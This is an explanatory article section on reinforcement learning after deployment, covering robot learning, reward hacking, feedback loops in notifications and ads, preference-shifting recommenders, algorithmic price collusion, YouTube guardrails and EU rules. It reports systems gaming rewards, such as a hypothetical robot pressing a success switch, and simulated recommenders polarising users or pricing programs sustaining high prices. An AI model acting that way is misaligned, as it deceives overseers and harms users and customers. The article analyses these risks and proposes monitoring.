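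Later work mostly follows the same division. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) rewards a two-legged robot only for following speed commands, and treats torque, joint speed, acceleration, posture and gait as constraints. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) also stops the rewards when a limit is violated, to avoid penalties that are hard to tune. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lets engineers set different limits in training and in use, which could spare them some retraining. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adapts the reward weights automatically, but only for limits on quantities that the robot senses in its own body, so it would not cover a limit on the robot's distance from a person.

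### Robots that improve at their own task

The walking robots above learned entirely in simulators. Cloth, cardboard and coffee grounds are much harder to simulate, which is a good reason to let a robot practise with the real materials. A 2024 survey by Tang and colleagues found little such practice outside laboratories, but two companies have since reported results from longer and more practical tasks.

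The first is Physical Intelligence, which describes its system in *π∗0.6* (2025). The policy is a vision-language-action network that controls two arms, and the reward is the same for every task:

- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- a large penalty at the end of a failed one
- −1 for every other step

A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 200 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 100. The robot is then 50 steps ahead of expectation, and the software labels the robot's actions as positive. Actions that don't do well enough get a negative label. The policy learns from all these recordings with the label as an extra input, and when the robot is working, the software always sets the label to positive.

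Training starts with human demonstrations. The robot then makes its own attempts, and an expert watches some of them and takes over to correct mistakes. The software labels every correction as positive. The team notes that experts don't always intervene well and can't teach fine points such as speed, so the corrections serve mainly to prevent large failures. One round of practice often produced a clear improvement.

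The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso, and folding, labelling and stacking cardboard boxes for a factory. On varied laundry and espresso, the method more than doubled successes per hour and more than halved the failure rate. The laundry figures come from button-up shirts, one of the hardest of the eleven kinds of clothing. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, cites this work when it says that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale, but the results are one company's measurements of its own system.

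Successes per hour combine speed and reliability in one number, which can hide differences in failure rate. A robot that makes 20 attempts an hour and fails half of them scores the same as one that makes 10 and never fails, but someone has to clean up after the first robot's failures. The reward has a similar trade-off. If a failure is penalized as much as 1,000 steps, saving 100 steps is worth up to a 10-percentage-point higher chance of failure. Force, wear and danger to bystanders count only if they turn a success into a failure, so separate safety functions have to control them.

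The second company, the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, ran a pilot with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer in which robots learned directly on a production line, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025). AgiBot claimed that the robots acquired new skills in tens of minutes and completed 100% of their tasks, under what it called near-production conditions. The article doesn't give the number of attempts.

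In April, AGIBOT (2026) announced that its G2 robots had joined Longcheer's tablet lines, where they load tablets into test equipment and remove them. The company said the deployment combines reinforcement learning with checks in simulation and computing on the robot. A public livestream from the factory followed in June. The table lists these claims beside Physical Intelligence's results.

| Work | Speed | Success or failure | Human help | Measured by |
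|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry and espresso, 2025 | Successes per hour more than doubled | Failures more than halved | Corrections during training | Physical Intelligence, with human raters |
| Longcheer pilot, 2025 | Skills learned in tens of minutes | 100% completed | No figure | AgiBot |
| Tablet line, April 2026 | Up to 310 tablets an hour, 19–20 seconds per operation | Over 99% success | "Minimal", no count | AgiBot |
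| Livestream, June 2026 | 17,625 tablets in over 64 hours | 99.99% of 64,828 tasks | No figure | AgiBot |

One operation every 19 to 20 seconds is at most 190 an hour, so the 310 tablets must come from several robots or from handling more than one tablet at a time. Business Today's *17,625 tablets inspected in less than 3 days* gives livestream figures that work out at no more than about 275 tablets an hour for eight robots together. In its June announcement, AGIBOT (2026) put the same event at about 100 cumulative hours, without explaining the difference.

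A success rate of 99.99% would mean six or seven failures in the livestream. At the 99% reported in April, a shift of 3,000 tablets could have had up to 30 failures. The improvement would matter a lot to a factory, but outsiders would need to know what counted as a failure and whether tasks rescued by a person counted as successes. AgiBot also hasn't published a comparison with the same robots without reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's contribution to these results is unknown.

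AgiBot's customers have continued to expand their use of its robots. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Lands a Major Customer in Semiconductor Packaging* (2026) reported in November that the first G2 robots were loading trays at a chip-testing plant in Shanghai. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) described plans for dozens more on smartphone test lines. Orders suggest that the robots are useful, but other factories also need to know how often they fail. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) is closer to what they need, because it analyses the failures of a robot that places accessory bags in packages on a factory floor.

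### Real robots that exploit their reward

The car that stopped on the slip road and the plane held still by a bug were both simulated. Well-documented cases on physical robots are very rare, and none of the hardware results above involves a robot that fooled a sensor or a success detector.

The closest example to reward hacking is Solo-12 not climbing stairs sideways. A robot can often get part of the reward for following speed commands without moving. Under the exponential version in the KAIST team's twelve-term reward, a robot told to walk at 0.5 m/s gets 78% of the full speed reward for standing still. Climbing also risks breaking limits, which would reduce all later reward. If Solo-12's reward had a similar shape, waiting at the bottom of the stairs could have been a fairly good way to earn it. But the robot learned this behaviour in simulation and may never have found a safe way up,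 so this is at most a mild case of reward hacking.

In Physical Intelligence's tests, the robot sometimes folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. The team trained this out by counting a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. A detector that checked only for a folded shirt on the pile would have rewarded the fault. This was a bad habit rather than an exploit, but practice with such a detector could have made it permanent.

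There are few published cases of real robots exploiting their rewards, but this is weak evidence that it rarely happens. Policies trained in simulators tend to reveal their exploits there, before anyone runs them on a robot. Physical Intelligence relied on people to judge success, and people are harder to fool than a switch. Companies also have little reason to publish such failures.

The risk should grow as factories replace human judges with automatic ones. Suppose a test fixture reports success when a switch closes. A robot that keeps learning could discover that pressing the switch with its gripper counts as a success just as inserting the tablet does, and the reported success rate would rise. People can check for this by reviewing video of randomly chosen successes, but to confirm a claimed success rate of 99.99%, they would have to watch about 30,000 and find no false ones.

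## After launch: how systems change the users, markets and machines they learn from

Customers, competitors and ageing machines change in response to what a policy does, unlike a switch in a test fixture, which works the same way however often a robot presses it. A policy that worked well at launch can therefore gradually stop working well, and the data it collects may even make the change hard to see.

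### How a feedback loop works

In a *feedback loop*, a system's actions change the people, market or machine that its later data comes from. Suppose a policy runs a pump hard to save time. The bearings wear, and the pump needs more power to deliver the same flow. When the policy is retrained on data from the worn pump, it may run the pump even harder to keep up the flow, which wears the bearings faster.

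*Drift* is a change that the system didn't cause, such as warmer cooling water in summer. Drift and a feedback loop can both raise power use, but retraining on recent data usually helps with drift and can add to the damage in a feedback loop. To tell them apart, a team needs comparable users or machines that stay under the old policy. For example, warm water affects every pump, while extra wear caused by the new policy appears only on the pumps it runs.

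The same thing can happen with notifications. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, all with notifications turned on. Each user visits 3 times a week if sent one message a day, and 3.3 times if sent two. Anyone who turns notifications off visits only 0.5 times a week. The company doesn't know that 200 of its users are easily annoyed. Each week, 0.2% of the easily annoyed users who still have notifications on turn them off if they get one message a day, and 5% do if they get two. The other 800 never turn them off.

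| Weeks since launch | Weekly visits, one message a day | Weekly visits, two a day | People who have opted out, two a day | Weekly opt-out rate among the rest, two a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 13 | 2,987 | 3,027 | 97 | 0.6% |
| 26 | 2,975 | 2,888 | 147 | 0.3% |
| 52 | 2,951 | 2,779 | 186 | 0.1% |

In a one-week A/B test, sending two messages a day instead of one would increase visits by 10%. But two messages a day fall behind one after 17 weeks, and over the whole year they bring 1.2% fewer visits.

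Retraining would make this worse. By the end of the year, the weekly opt-out rate in the logs has fallen from 1% to 0.1% because the people who minded the messages have already opted out, not because anyone has become more tolerant. A policy trained on recent logs would therefore treat a second daily message as almost harmless and might send a third. Measuring visits per reachable user would hide the problem, because in every week of the year, people who still get two messages a day visit 10% more often than people who get one.

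Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a narrower loop in a real system. Models trained on engagement can favour the friends and types of content that someone has already responded to. A person who often opens one friend's stories then gets notifications mostly about that friend and has fewer chances to respond to anyone else. According to Meta, the notifications can come to feel like spam, and people may turn them off. Its remedy lowers the score of a notification that resembles recent ones:

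score = predicted engagement × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification matches a recent one in some respect, such as its author, and 0 otherwise. Each w sets the penalty for that match. Suppose the penalties are 0.4 for the same author and 0.2 for the same type of content. A notification that matches on both drops from a predicted score of 0.10 to 0.048, and ranks below one about another friend that scores 0.06. Meta reports significantly fewer notifications and a higher click rate, but gives no figures. Sending fewer weak notifications raises the click rate almost automatically, and Meta, like LinkedIn, doesn't report how many people turned notifications off.

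### What long experiments have found

Google's search advertising team studied whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which the team calls *ads blindness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why a long A/B test is not enough to measure this. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks immediately, and this immediate effect varies with the seasons and with other updates to the site. The variation can be larger than the slow change in people's habits that the team wanted to detect.

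The team therefore added a *post-period*. For about three months, one group sees the changed ads while a control group sees the usual ones. In the post-period, both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference between them must come from what they saw earlier. For example, if people who had seen extra ads now click on 3.8% of ads and the control group clicks on 4%, the extra ads made people 5% less willing to click.

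A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends. To track the change during the treatment, each day the team randomly selected a new group from people who normally saw the usual ads and showed them the changed ads for that day only. Comparing this group with the long-term group isolates the effect of past exposure, because both groups see the same ads that day.

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. People's willingness to click gradually rose or fell to a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. According to the team, this was good for both users and the business, although short-term A/B tests might have suggested that more ads bring in more money. A policy trained to maximise revenue over a two-week test could therefore have rejected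 the cut.

This is strong evidence that users adapt, because the experiments were randomised and the method separates habits from immediate effects. However, the evidence comes from Google. The experiments followed browser cookies, so they lost track of anyone who deleted their cookies, although the team checked for several kinds of bias.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments that experts from 15 online platforms discussed at a workshop, including one on notifications that Facebook ran for more than a year. In three of these cases, the early result pointed the wrong way.

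| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking | Impressions rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the holdout group after three months |

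The workshop's participants still considered such reversals rare, and thought that published accounts exaggerate them because reversals make better stories. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft's researchers could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

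These figures are less reassuring for a notification policy. Reversals are most common when a change affects the quality of what people see, and sending more messages usually means including weaker ones. The Netflix comparison also stops at two months, when two messages a day are still ahead in the example above.

The size of an effect changes over time more often than its direction. When Pinterest added badges, the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. The effects of advertising on the music service Pandora more than doubled between two months and one year. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test shows about 28% of the final effect and a three-month test about 88%.

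An Instagram experiment shows one way to send fewer messages without losing visits. Meta (2022) dropped half of the eligible daily digest notifications at random, then trained a network to predict the value of sending each one:

value = P(active if sent) − P(active if dropped)

Suppose one user has a 30% chance of clicking on a notification, and receiving it would raise their activity from 94% to 95% of days. Another has only a 10% chance of clicking, but the notification would raise their activity from 35% to 45% of days. A system that predicts clicks would favour the first user, although the notification adds ten percentage points to the second user's activity and only one to the first's. Meta reports sending substantially fewer notifications than under its click model, with no decline in engagement. Its account omits the size of the reduction and the length of the test.

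The evidence on whether ads harm users is mixed. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering 10 million people. People who saw intrusive ads produced up to 6% less traffic, and the reduction continued over sixty days. In a nine-year randomised experiment on Facebook, some users saw no ads at all. According to Collis's slides, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, American users with ads valued the service at $48.53 and those without at $52.90. The 95% interval for the difference runs from $12.82 lower with ads to $4.07 higher, so ordinary ads may do little harm on average.

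### Recommenders that could change what people want

A reinforcement learning policy that maximises long-term clicks might learn to predict people and also to make them easier to predict.

Suppose that someone clicks on half of the articles in a varied mix. If a recommender shows only partisan articles, the person clicks on 30% of the first ten, then becomes more partisan and clicks on 80% of the rest. With a discount factor of 0.9 per article, the varied mix has a higher return than the partisan articles, 5.0 compared with 4.7. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 changes the returns to 10.0 for the varied mix and 12.0 for the partisan articles, so a small change in the discount factor can make changing the person the policy with the higher return.

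Krueger and colleagues, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), separate three questions about such a policy. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would increase performance, *revealed* if the learner would discover the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. In the example, the incentive is present even when the discount factor is zero, because partisan articles bring more clicks in the long run, but a learner that counts only the next click won't find it. In the paper's simulations, an outer training process that selected among learners by their later performance could reveal the incentive again. A company does something similar when it keeps whichever version wins its month-long tests.

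In two other simulations, recommenders learned to act on the incentive. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning recommender on simulated readers of political news. It learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, then show them content that matched their polarised views. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll and colleagues (2022), recommenders trained for long-term engagement changed simulated users' preferences. The paper proposes predicting these shifts before launch and penalising those that go beyond what the designers consider safe.

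The researchers wrote the rules by which their simulated users change, so the simulations show only what a learner would do with people who are as easy to influence as those rules assume. Real people may be harder to influence because they also have friends, jobs and other sources of news. It is also hard to decide which changes in taste are safe, because people's tastes change under any recommender and some of the changes are welcome.

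Tests on real users have mostly found small effects. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a large change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

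Cunningham and colleagues caution against concluding that platforms have no effect. These experiments compare one ranking with another for individual viewers, but publishers also respond to ranking. In 2019, Facebook found that operators based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages for particular American identity groups, and that they mostly reposted material that had already attracted high engagement. An A/B test on viewers misses this adaptation because both groups see posts from the same publishers. An average can also hide a large effect on a minority, since a 1% change overall could be a 10% change for a tenth of users.

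In a 2025 field experiment, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers on X (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*). After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had changed by about two points on a 100-point scale. This shows that a feed can shift attitudes, but the researchers chose how to rerank the posts. It is still unknown whether a deployed policy has learned to shift attitudes for reward.

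### Pricing programs that learn from each other

When several sellers use learning programs to set prices, each program learns from a market that the others are also changing. Rawat describes *algorithmic collusion* as independent pricing programs learning to keep prices above the competitive level.

The best-known example is a simulation by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In the main version, two sellers each use Q-learning to choose one of 15 prices. The programs observe both sellers' last prices and can't communicate. The researchers measured the outcome as:

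profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. It was usually between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

Such a response keeps prices up by making undercutting less profitable than staying at the high price. Suppose each seller earns 10 per period at the high price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 once, then 4 in each of the next three periods while prices are low. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying at the high price for all four periods is worth 37.1, and undercutting is worth 25.8.

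One criticism is that learning took too long to matter in practice, averaging about 850,000 periods in the main example. That is over 2,300 years at one price change a day, but only about 20 months at one a minute. A company could also train its program in a simulator first.

Other critics argue that the result depends on how the programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let each program also calculate what it would have earned at every other price, and prices fell to near the competitive level. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) suggests that the programs settle on high prices because they explore too little, not because they have learned to punish each other. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023) that researchers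 can distinguish the two cases by checking whether retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable. The test seems sensible, although customers pay the higher price in both cases.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of stations that used pricing software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (first released as a working paper in 2020) they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one appeared to adopt the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit software that needed time to learn.

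The study doesn't identify which algorithm the stations used. It may have been reinforcement learning, but fixed rules that quickly match a rival's price could also discourage price cuts. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, but it reveals little about which kind of software does so.

A seller would struggle to detect the problem using its own A/B tests, because they measure whether a higher price is profitable given how rivals behave now. EU competition law is also hard to apply here, because it prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies, and programs that learn separately to keep prices high may involve neither.

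### YouTube's automatic guardrails

Even without a feedback loop, a routine update can shift measures that nobody meant to change. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, describe how YouTube corrects such shifts automatically. Its ranking formula has a main objective and a minimum level, or guardrail, for each of several secondary measures. The software looks for the smallest adjustment that satisfies all of the guardrails:

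minimise w₁² + w₂² + … subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ εᵢ for every secondary measure i

Each weight in w applies to one secondary measure in the ranking, Sᵢ(w) is the level of measure i under those weights, and εᵢ is its guardrail, the minimum acceptable level. If a measure meets its guardrail without added weight, its weight is zero.

YouTube estimates the effect of a weight by putting two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. This provides data on videos that the normal ranking might rarely show. For each pair, the software works out which video would rank higher with a given weight and records, for example, whether the viewer liked it. Suppose the guardrail for likes is 5%. If the higher-ranked videos have like rates of 4.6% with a weight of 0, 4.9% with 0.1, 5.1% with 0.2 and 5.2% with 0.3, the software chooses 0.2. It repeats the search regularly,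 for instance daily, with separate weights for each version of the system under test.

Chang and colleagues tested this live with a model they had altered to lower one secondary measure. The measure fell by 13.40% with fixed weights and by 2.25% with automatic weights. The automatic weights removed about 83% of the drop, but the remaining drop was still nearly three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining causes. A similar test on a second measure is harder to interpret because, with fixed weights, the alteration raised that measure by 0.39% instead of lowering it.

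The estimates for the first measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the live results across 100 earlier A/B tests. That leaves about a third of the variation in live results unexplained, so a team still needs live tests to confirm that a measure stays above its guardrail.

The system searches a grid of weights and is not itself a reinforcement learner. It protects only what YouTube measures. A like rate can stay at 5% while people who dislike the recommendations stop visiting, because those people no longer appear in the data. The weight is worth monitoring, as a Lagrange multiplier is. If it has to rise each month to keep the like rate the same, something is pushing the rate down, even though the chart of likes looks flat.

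### EU rules on manipulation and recommenders

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

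The ban can cover a system that has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not its objective. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy can find a manipulative technique that nobody designed. The word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about such cases, but the Act's recitals state that the company need not have intended the harm. They also state that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. An annoying notification is therefore very unlikely to break the ban, but a policy that learned to send betting offers to people trying to stop gambling might.

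The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, deals with recommenders more directly. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require the same platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and to take steps to reduce them.

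In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and therefore breached the Act, citing its push notifications and highly personalised recommender among other features. The annual assessment gives a large platform a legal reason to run long experiments, since users' clicks over two weeks are a poor measure of their well-being.

### A monitoring procedure

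A smaller company has no such duty, but it can detect most harm that develops slowly with fairly simple measures. It should set up these measures before launch, because it can't recreate a control group afterwards.

1. Log the outcomes that matter separately from the reward. If the reward counts visits, the team should also record opt-outs, deleted accounts and answers to short surveys. One participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe warned about teams that find a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then send a notification every seven days. This raises the early number and breaks the link. For a pump, a useful separate measure is the power it draws at one standard setting, which the team can check every month however the policy normally runs it.

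2. Keep a randomly chosen holdout group on the old policy for at least several months. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to each group, even people who have since left. If the new policy keeps changing, the team should also keep a second group on its first version, or it won't be able to tell which update caused a later problem. A plant with one machine can alternate controllers by day, as in the cooling trials, but this can't measure wear, because both controllers use the same equipment.

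3. Track complaints and manual overrides. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few percent of users touch the ranking controls, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that people are content. Comparing the rate with the holdout group's is more informative. In a plant, the log should mark every action that an operator changed. Otherwise, retraining may credit the policy with results that the operator achieved.

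4. Set rollback triggers on measures that respond early. In the notification example, two messages a day cause 10 opt-outs per 1,000 users in the first week, compared with 0.4 for one message, while visits take 17 weeks to fall behind. Waiting is expensive because going back doesn't restore the users who have opted out. If the company returns to one message after 26 weeks, visits drop from 2,888 to about 2,632 in the next week, so a late rollback looks like a mistake. Triggers also have to allow for normal variation, such as YouTube's 0.8% from routine retraining.

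5. Name one person who may change the reward weights, limits and guardrail levels. That person records each old and new value, the reason for the change, and the result expected from it. Software may adjust weights every day, as YouTube's does, but only within a range that this person has approved. The person should not be someone whose bonus depends on the measure that the reward counts.
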